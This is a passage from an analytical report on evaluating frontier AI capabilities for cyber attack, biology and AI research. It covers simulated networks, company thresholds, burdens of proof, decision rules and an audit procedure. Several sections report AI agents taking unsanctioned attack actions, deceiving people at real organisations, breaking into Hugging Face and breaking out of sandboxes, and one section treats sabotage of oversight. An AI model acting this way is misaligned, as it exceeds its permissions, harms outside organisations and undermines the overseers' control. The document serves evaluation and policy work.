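Testers can check the extrapolation by restoring something the simulation left out and seeing whether models still succeed. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents defended a simulated network while another agent attacked it. With no defender, the attacker ran for two sessions of about five and four hours, took over the company network in the second, and had full control of 11 of the 13 machines. Against a defender, it still won, but it took about 12 hours and gained full control of only six machines. This shows that an active defender can slow an attack without stopping it, but one defended attack on this network can't show how often a defender would stop one.

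AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted route to the goal. A failure therefore does not necessarily show that a model lacks the skill, since there might be no route to find. A success is more impressive, because the model has to find a route that the builders did not know about.

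GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy, are at the level OpenAI calls Critical for cyber capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are 74% and 72%, respectively. An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. If that run were counted as a failure, the lower end for GPT-6 Astra would still be 62%.

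Zero Energy is harder to attack than some real networks and easier than others. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, along with the models' own safeguards. The network also had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

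A setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. The result is therefore good evidence about what the models can do once inside a network, but not about whether they can get in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

Haigh said the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. Nobody can estimate that share from one simulated network.

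### Trying models on real systems

AISI has also tested models on a system it did not build for testing them, a staging copy of its own research platform with the same defences as the live version. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, in which models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that the researcher was not supposed to see. Several models found and exploited critical flaws that AISI had not known about, and one found a five-step attack for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it.

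This evidence is much closer to the criterion than that from either simulated network, because the flaws and the defences were both real. It supports the inference that models that can chain steps in a simulation can also do so in practice. But the models again started from inside the network, and results from one organisation can't establish a success rate for organisations in general.

A larger exercise looked for flaws in public government code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine organisations, at a cost of £13,000 in tokens. Not every finding was a possible break-in, because departments had already dealt with some of the weaknesses by other means. In AISI's exercise too, an experienced engineer judged that many of the flaws the model identified by reading code were less serious than it reported, or impossible to exploit.

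The government exercise also gives some evidence against relying on rankings, because many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well when they had well-designed software around them. Large gaps between models on a simulated attack may therefore overstate how much they differ at scanning code in a real one.

### What the 2026 incidents add

Some models have attacked real organisations without anyone intending it, as in the break-in at Hugging Face in July. In August AISI disclosed an incident of its own. According to RANE's *Cyber AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026), agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action during a cyber test and tried to deceive people in real organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given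 the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, and that agents misused it in a small number of runs. AISI calls its incident one of several across the sector.

The Hugging Face break-in showed that one real intrusion is enough to refute a claim that similar models can't carry out such an attack under similar conditions. A simulation cannot refute that claim as directly, because someone can always object that the simulated network was too easy to break into.

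The incidents do not provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many opportunities the models had. Two break-ins in 20 opportunities would be a rate of 10%, and two in 20,000 would be 0.01%. Even a developer that knows how many tests it ran would have to decide which of them gave a model an opportunity to attack an outsider. The known incidents are also the ones that somebody noticed and disclosed, so they may not be typical.

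The observed outcomes may not match the claim either. The developer of the hacking exercise wants to know whether its released model could attack a small accounting firm. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, not used by an attacker. A technology company may have better defences than an accounting firm, but it may also have more systems exposed to the internet, so it isn't clear which is easier to attack.

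Incidents depend on a model's inclination to attack as well as its ability. A model that could break into a company but kept to its task would cause no incident. Simulations are better than incidents for measuring inclination, because testers can count the runs in which no attack occurred. AISI ran such simulations in September and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models.

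Attacks by criminals or states involve attackers closer to those described in most misuse claims. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. But "AI-assisted" could mean that a model ran the attack or that it wrote one email, so the label alone is not evidence of uplift.

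### Faster training code and the pace of research

AI developers use their own models for research, so they can see both the models' test scores and their effect on real work. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up code for training an AI model. The speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Yet in September 2026 the company reported finding no sustained doubling of research progress attributable to AI.

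The two findings are compatible, because research includes much more than speeding up code. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose a fifth of research work speeds up by as much as the training code does. A 3-fold gain would make research as a whole 15% faster, and a 52-fold gain would make it 24% faster. The test result is 17 times higher in the second case, but research is only slightly faster. A 52-fold gain would have to apply to 51% of the work to double the speed of research.

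This calculation favors the models. Code that runs 52 times faster does not let a researcher finish her work 52 times sooner, and engineers have probably spent years optimizing a company's own training code, so there is less left to gain.

Anthropic's finding of "no sustained doubling" would also be true if AI had made research 80% faster. To work out how much progress is due to AI, the company has to estimate how fast research would have gone without it, while its staff and computing power were changing too. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because its threshold for AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress. Still, the contrast between this finding and the 52-fold gain is strong evidence that the gain does not measure research speed.

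### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, directly studied the work that the training-code test leaves out. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to specialised chips to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers, acting as conference reviewers.

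The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a 24-hour extension and a request for a more readable draft. The authors nonetheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The transcripts help explain why. The paper describes the agents' initial hypotheses as reasonable, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the work, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software failed in much the same way, except that this agent used up its budget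 in just over two days.

Two failures alone are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, by the zero-success calculation. The low scores and similar mistakes make the result more convincing than the count alone does. But the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

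A conference decision is an imperfect criterion. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. This is one reason to prefer detailed grading by people who have spent months on the question.

The study is evidence against inferring research ability from engineering ability, at least for mid-2026 models. It provides less evidence about whether AI can accelerate the field. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that faster progress may not require agents to answer open-ended questions if much of the work consists of improving well-defined measures.

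### Recording the prediction first

After an outcome is known, a developer can usually find a reading of the earlier score that fits it. Back-testing prevents this. Before the outcome, the developer records what the argument predicts, how probable it is, by what date, and what result would count against it. Afterwards, the developer compares the prediction with what happened and looks for the inference that failed. One common measure of error is the Brier score for a single prediction,

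(p − o)²

where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their coauthors before running the experiments. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, which scores 0.09 after a rejection. The median forecast was 60% that the agents would produce some finding of interest to the authors. The agents did, so that forecast scores 0.16. Two papers barely test the forecasts, even though these scores look good. Two independent rejections had a 49% chance under the 30% forecast and would have had a 90% chance under a 5% forecast, so the result favours the lower figure by less than two to one.

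The coauthors were more clearly wrong about engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but the agents resolved all but one of the obstacles they met. Seven of the eleven also expected the agents to select results that looked good, but Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the experiments failed.

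Progress in AI hacking has repeatedly surprised AISI. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had fitted the trends to past results and did not offer them as forecasts, so this was not strictly a failed prediction. The Zero Energy test is a clearer case, because AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* adds that AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber progress throughout the year and that models still exceeded them.

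Even this case is hard to score, because AISI presumably made its prediction about the network as designed, and the setup error let the models start further inside. A strict judge could say nobody has tested the prediction yet. AISI could have avoided the ambiguity by recording in advance how it would score the prediction if the test departed from the design.

The experts Hong and colleagues surveyed about their laboratory trial made the opposite error and expected models to help novices far more than the trial found. So readers cannot correct expert forecasts simply by assuming that AI will do better than experts expect. Accurate predictions about hacking would also be little reason to trust the same people's predictions about biology.

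All of these are predictions about test results, and none covers the whole argument from a score to harm in the world. A developer could test more of that argument for cyber attack. The developer of the hacking exercise might predict from its model's failures that the model will break into no more than 2% of small companies, and then ask 50 of them for permission to try. If the model got into five, the prediction would almost certainly be wrong, since a 2% rate would produce five or more break-ins only about three times in a thousand. If all five break-ins involved leaked passwords, a route the exercise never tested, the developer would also know which inference had failed.

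Predictions about uncontrolled attacks are harder to check, because people act on them. If a developer predicts that its model will help criminals break into hospital computer systems, it may withhold the model, and hospitals may improve their security. A year without such attacks would then be poor evidence that the prediction was wrong. The developer should therefore record which safeguards and defences its prediction assumes, and check the prediction only where those conditions held.

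## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been crossed

Two people can accept the same capability claim and still disagree about whether to release the model. The last inference, from a capability claim to an action, therefore needs its own warrant about the possible harms and benefits and how to weigh them, which no test can supply.

Companies usually build that warrant into their capability thresholds. A threshold makes decisions quicker but hides how close each decision was. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated a medium risk for persuasion, although the voice version was low risk and the text version only "marginally" crossed the threshold.

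### Weighing two mistakes

The developer can make two mistakes. It can act against a danger that does not exist, for example by withholding a harmless model, at a cost of c_a. Or it can miss a real danger, at a cost of c_m. If P is the probability that the model is dangerous, acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × c_a and doing nothing has an expected cost of P × c_m. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

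P > c_a / (c_a + c_m)

Suppose a missed danger would do 1,000 times as much harm as needless action. The developer should then act if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Before testing, the developer thinks this probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The model fails every dangerous task, and the developer judges that a dangerous model would be a tenth as likely to do this as a harmless one. This likelihood ratio of 0.1 changes the odds to 1 to 90, a probability of about 1.1%. That is much lower than before testing but still 11 times the cut-off, so the developer should act.

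A second, independent clean result of the same strength would lower the probability that the model is dangerous to 0.11%, still slightly above the cut-off. To get below the cut-off, the developer needs a combined likelihood ratio under 0.009. More tests of the same kind cannot achieve that ratio if the developer thinks a dangerous model would have even a 1% chance of hiding its ability from every test.

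Nobody knows how much worse a miss would be than needless action, but the developer may not need to know. At odds of 1 to 90, the developer should act if a miss would be more than 90 times as bad, so someone who thinks it would be 500 times as bad and someone who thinks it would be 50,000 times as bad can agree on what to do. The starting probability is harder to agree on. Someone who started at 0.5% would end at 0.05% and do nothing.

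### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that acting removes the danger completely and costs nothing extra when the danger is real. Most safeguards cost the same whether or not the danger is real, and they prevent only some of the harm. If a safeguard costs k and prevents a share e of the expected harm, it is worth having when P exceeds k / (e × c_m). For example, if k is a thousandth of c_m, a safeguard that prevents half the harm is worth having when P exceeds 0.2%.

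Developers also have more than two options. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos. Each option has different drawbacks, and so has its own cut-off for the probability of danger. For example, a 1.1% chance of danger may justify filters but not a ban.

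A company that counts only its own losses will set the cut-off too high, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company.

The rule also treats a model as either dangerous or harmless, but capability comes in degrees, and someone has to choose the level that counts as dangerous. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud describes how his team at Anthropic tried to choose that level for sabotage by AI models. The team could not defend any way of combining separate limits on skills such as hacking, planning and social engineering, so it measured the results of single interactions, simulated a year-long deployment with hundreds of thousands of these interactions, and worked backwards to a limit.

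If a year includes 200,000 interactions and the developer accepts a 1% chance of at least one successful sabotage in that year, the chance in each interaction can be at most about 5 in 100 million. Confirming a rate that low would take about 60 million trials if the only evidence were that sabotage failed in every trial. The developer would therefore have to base part of its argument on the oversight that catches sabotage. Duvenaud's team included overseers in some of its tests.

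### Two burdens of proof

A policy can require a company to act only once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, or to act unless someone has ruled the danger out. If either showing requires 95% confidence, the first rule calls for action when the probability of danger is at least 95%, and the second when it is above 5%. The rules therefore give different results for any probability between 5% and 95%. A company following the first rule behaves as if needless action were 19 times as bad as missing a real danger, and the second rule reverses that ratio.

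A company that must act only if danger is proven benefits from testing less. Requiring it to rule danger out would instead give it a reason to test more.

Anthropic used the second burden in May 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the degree of help with weapons that company policy linked to AI Safety Level 3, so it released the model with that level's safeguards.

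### OpenAI and biology

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra in biology combines both burdens. OpenAI's High level covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of four tests for that level, with thresholds based on how well experts did.

| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as successes | Threshold |
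|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High because three of the four results exceeded their thresholds. The tacit-knowledge score exceeds its threshold only when refusals count as successes. Counting refusals this way is a sensible precaution against underestimating a model, but it would be a poor way to prove that a model is dangerous.

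OpenAI's stated warrant is that a main obstacle for novices is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. This warrant rests on an unstated assumption that a novice could turn a model's correct answers into successful laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found only weak and mixed evidence of that for 2025 models, and OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion. Acting on an uncertain warrant makes sense if failing to detect a dangerous capability would be much worse than adding needless safeguards, but OpenAI does not estimate the harm from either.

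The Critical level covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. For this level, OpenAI used four design-related tests of biological prediction, such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra missed all four thresholds, coming closest on a test where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

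For the protein test, OpenAI argues that the task is more constrained than open-ended design, so a low score may indicate limited Critical capability. That warrant is reasonable for one route to the threshold, but OpenAI also relies on an unstated warrant that no model could reach the threshold by a route the four tests miss. None of the tests covers the whole engineering cycle, for example. OpenAI also describes its evaluation results as only a lower bound on capability.

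OpenAI therefore acted on suspicion at the High level but required more positive evidence at the Critical level. A company could defend this difference if the Critical safeguards were far more burdensome. But a missed danger at that level would also do more harm, so the company needs to weigh that harm against the burden. The thresholds are provisional. OpenAI writes that setting three of the four was difficult, and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

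### OpenAI and cyber attack

OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had reached Critical capability for cyber attack. When it announced on 7 August that it could not rule this out, it also paused any internal work that used Astra without meeting new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Its evidence was strong preliminary results and expert judgement. The unstated warrant was that a few weeks of unprotected work could be worse than a pause.

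By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. Because the answers might have leaked into the training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

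The published evidence covers one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" systems. OpenAI assumes, without saying so, that a model able to break these two could break many others. This is plausible because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software. If the assumption is wrong, OpenAI will have been more cautious than necessary.

A mistake in the next step would be more serious. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September on the grounds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In tests designed to get past its restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring provide further protection against the requests it does not refuse. OpenAI says these layers together reduce the risk enough, but it does not specify how much risk remains or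 how much would be too much, so a reader could accept every test result and still think the release was wrong.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic calls its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons CB-1, and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. To support this, it compares Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic had decided was below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had led to that decision.

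The stated warrant is that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts. One unstated assumption is that its users could not make up for the weaknesses, but a capable scientist might discard nine bad suggestions and use the tenth.

That assumption matters less under the threshold's current wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company documents, CB-2 originally concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now requires a model that could do the work of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. This change could affect which models cross the threshold, although Anthropic calls it a clarification. A model with poor scientific judgement might meet the original wording by saving an expert team months of work, but still fall well short of replacing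 the experts.

Arguing by comparison also lets small differences add up. If each new model scores 20% higher than the last on some measure, each comparison shows only a modest change, but after five releases the score is about two and a half times as high. Anthropic could prevent this drift by comparing each model with a fixed level of performance as well as with its predecessor.

The newest card shows why a fixed level would help. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and again decided that the model was below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new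 or important an idea was. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, it is unclear whether 25 days would have been enough, or whether only a higher feasibility score would count.

Anthropic did not rely entirely on the CB-2 finding. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its earlier Fable models, so an error in the finding would do less harm.

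### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much can depend on the burden of proof. In September the company reported no sustained doubling due to AI, and in November METR published its own investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

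If AI caused two thirds of the extra speed, for example, the central estimate for its contribution would be a factor of 1.6, with a range of about 1.3 to 2.2. Because this range includes 2, a company that acts only on proven danger could say AI had not reached the threshold of a doubling, while a company that acts unless it can rule danger out would have to treat the threshold as crossed.

METR also examined Anthropic's earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra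 making the stronger claim that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed already.

Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, though he notes that METR's estimate refers to a later internal model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how it stands against its policy.

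### Whether development should stop when assumptions are unjustified

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would make the stricter burden a regulatory requirement. Development would stop if a developer could not justify its assumptions, which for high-risk systems would have to hold "with very high probability". It would also stop if tests showed a sufficiently high probability of danger.

The cost rule supports this proposal if a missed danger would be catastrophic. An assumption that nobody can justify leaves some probability of danger that a clean result cannot remove, and that probability can be small and still exceed a cut-off of 0.1%.

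Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify some of the assumptions about autonomous systems. If their rule were applied strictly to those systems, every developer would have to stop, whatever its model did in the tests. That might be the right policy, and it would give companies a strong reason to pay for research into better evaluations. But evaluation results would no longer affect the decision, so the policy's supporters would have to argue from the general danger of advanced AI and accept all the drawbacks of stopping.

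Limited pauses are already expensive. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" from the company's new security standards and estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

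Stopping also means losing benefits, some of which protect against harm. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's own test, and that Mozilla uses Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser. If developers stop needlessly, defenders may find fewer such flaws before attackers do, which would let some attacks succeed.

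Most halts would also be needless, about 90 in every 91 if the chance of danger is 1.1%. Stopping would still be right if a miss did 1,000 times as much harm as a needless halt, because 90 needless halts would do less harm than one missed danger. But if a miss did only 20 times as much harm, the cut-off would be 4.8% and the same evidence would not justify stopping. Less disruptive measures, such as better security or access for fewer people, could still be justified at 1.1%. Because the case for a halt depends so much on the harm a halt does, a regulator should consider those measures first and require a halt only where they would leave too much risk.

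### Safety margins

A developer that waits to act until tests show that a model has reached the dangerous level will often be too late, because tests miss some of what a model can do and the next model may arrive before the next test. A safety margin allows for both problems by setting the threshold for action below the dangerous level.

Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a person 40 hours. The developer tests every six months and thinks attackers could get the model to complete tasks twice as long as its own testers can. In February, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, so it would grow by a factor of 2.4 between tests. The developer should therefore set its trigger at 40 / (2 × 2.4), or about 8 hours. Since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, a careful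 developer would set it lower still, though no fixed margin is enough if a dangerous ability can appear suddenly.

Safeguards can also have safety margins. Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get past Opus 5.5's cyber restrictions while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests that its filters block. Such a margin can block many harmless requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 overall and about 40% fewer in biology, although Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. If they are, and users made similar requests of both models, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary. A company that keeps measuring how often it blocks harmless requests can narrow the margin without accepting more risk.

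### When a result expires

A clean result also becomes less reliable over time, even if the model stays the same, because people find new ways to use it. Under the decision rule, the result expires when the probability of danger rises back to the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.1%, the probability after thorough testing is 0.04%, and the developer thinks new methods add 0.01 percentage points a month, the result lasts six months. A result that only just met the cut-off would need to be renewed almost immediately.

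Anthropic has used a rule of this kind. According to its August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's policy required new tests if a model was notably more capable than its predecessor on automated tests, by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective computing power used in training, or if six months' worth of improvements in further training and elicitation had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4, but Anthropic ran some tests voluntarily.

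A fixed period between tests is easy to check, but it works only if progress is steady, and a single new tool could bring six months' worth of improvement in a week. A developer should therefore also retest after events such as the theft of the model's weights, a large fall in the price of running it, or the publication of a method that gets much better results from a similar model.

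## Auditing the argument from outside the company

OpenAI judged its own evidence when it decided Astra was safe enough to release, and Anthropic did the same when it decided Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. Outsiders can disagree, as METR did about AI research, but most see only what the company publishes. An auditor sees more, and checks the reasoning as well as the scores.

The procedure has seven steps, which combine Kane's method with the checks that Reynolds proposes for joining separate studies.

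1. Fix the claim. Before looking at any results, the auditor asks the developer to write the claim down with a model version, a task, a success rate and an expiry date. Otherwise the developer can shrink the claim to fit whatever the audit finds.
2. Reconstruct the unstated warrants. For each inference, the auditor asks what a person would have to believe to accept the evidence and still reject the conclusion. The developer may correct the reconstruction, so that nobody wastes a month refuting a warrant it never used.
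3. Request the backing for each warrant, along with a list of every relevant test the developer ran, including those it did not report.
4. Search for rebuttals, with help from outside experts and from employees who disagreed with the conclusion.
5. Rerun a sample of the tests, and reread a sample of the logs.
6. Check that the studies join.
7. Mark each inference supported, defeated or unresolved.

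An auditor who asks for documents before reconstructing the warrants will mostly get evidence for the warrants the developer already knew about. The auditor can check the grading with a small random sample of logs. If graders have wrongly marked 5% of a large set of runs as failures, an auditor who reads 59 randomly chosen logs has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

For the sixth step, Reynolds distinguishes studies that form a chain from studies that bear independently on the same claim, which he calls convergence. Convergence can strengthen a claim, but three tests built from the same materials are not independent. Anyone careful can compare two studies field by field, but the audit team needs at least one subject expert to notice a hidden factor that breaks the link between them.

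An inference is supported if the evidence meets a stated standard, defeated if specific evidence contradicts it, and unresolved if the evidence is missing or too imprecise. Reynolds wants each rating reported with its limits, and he opposes combining the ratings into one score. A developer can still support an unresolved inference with more evidence, but has to replace a defeated one or narrow the claim.

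### The ten failed runs under audit

The developer of the hacking exercise claims that its model "cannot" attack a small company on its own. When the auditor asks for a number, the developer claims that for the next six months the model, working alone, will get any given small company's client records in less than 5% of attempts. The auditor can object before reading any logs, because ten failures exclude only success rates above 26%.

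The auditor then reconstructs an unstated warrant: a model that cannot break in through an unpatched web server cannot break in any other way. The developer agrees that it relied on this warrant.

The developer hands over its logs, its engineers' notes and a list of every hacking exercise it has run. The logs show that the password tool crashed in two of the ten runs, and the engineers had marked both runs as failures. With only eight valid failures, the upper limit on the success rate rises to 31%. Each run also stopped at 5 million tokens, although the developer had reported only the ten-hour limit. The engineers' notes list their changes to the prompt but not how much each one helped.

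To search for rebuttals, the auditor hires a professional security tester, who suggests trying leaked passwords. They build a second simulated firm with a fully updated web server and give the model a password of the kind that criminals buy in bulk. The model copies the client records in 4 of 10 runs. If its true success rate were 5%, a result at least this high would happen about one time in a thousand. The developer could not defend its claim by averaging over all small companies, many of which have no leaked password, because attackers choose their targets.

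Next, the auditor repeats the original exercise 20 times with a working tool and 50 million tokens per run. This costs about $200, based on the average AISI reported for such runs. All 20 runs fail, though the security tester completes the exercise in an afternoon with the same tools.

The developer also cites the security firm's study of 200 junior testers, but nobody has supplied evidence that its findings about people apply to the model. It cites a second exercise that the model failed, but the same engineers built both exercises from the same template, so the second adds little evidence.

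| Inference | What the auditor found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A tool crashed in two runs, and the other eight are real failures | Supported for eight runs |
| Generalization | Twenty reruns failed, all on the original network | Supported for this network at a rate below 14%, unresolved for similar ones |
| Inability | Nobody recorded whether later changes to the prompt still helped, or tried a known-answer check | Unresolved |
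| Extrapolation | The model got into another simulated firm with a leaked password | Defeated |
| Decision | The claim it starts from has failed, and nobody tested how much the model helps a human attacker | Unresolved |

The evidence supports only a much narrower claim. Working alone with the tested prompt and tools and up to 50 million tokens, this release copies the client records from this simulated network in less than 14% of attempts, at 95% confidence. The 14% limit comes from the auditor's 20 runs, because the developer's eight had a smaller token budget. A single obstacle may have stopped every run, but that doesn't weaken the narrower claim, which covers only the network containing that obstacle.

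The narrower claim is true but almost useless for deciding whether to release the model. A developer that must rule out the danger would have to treat the unresolved inferences as failures too. Someone who read only the original result, "0 out of 10", could not have found the crashes or the token limit.

### What a developer should report

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The table matches each of the six categories of criteria with the inferences it helps a reader check.

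| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report must state | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent | Extrapolation |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and who or what graded the answers | Scoring and generalization |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and how testers tried to get its best performance | Inability |
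| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty | Generalization |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test | Extrapolation |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What result would have changed the conclusion | Decision |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. For example, a report with human graders has to describe them and how well they agreed, while one with an automated grader has to state whether anyone compared its grades with human grades.

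McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample answer for each criterion they explain. In one, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only slight evidence for it and would call for more tests. This asymmetry makes sense if a model that cannot choose the right answer from a list cannot help in a laboratory either.

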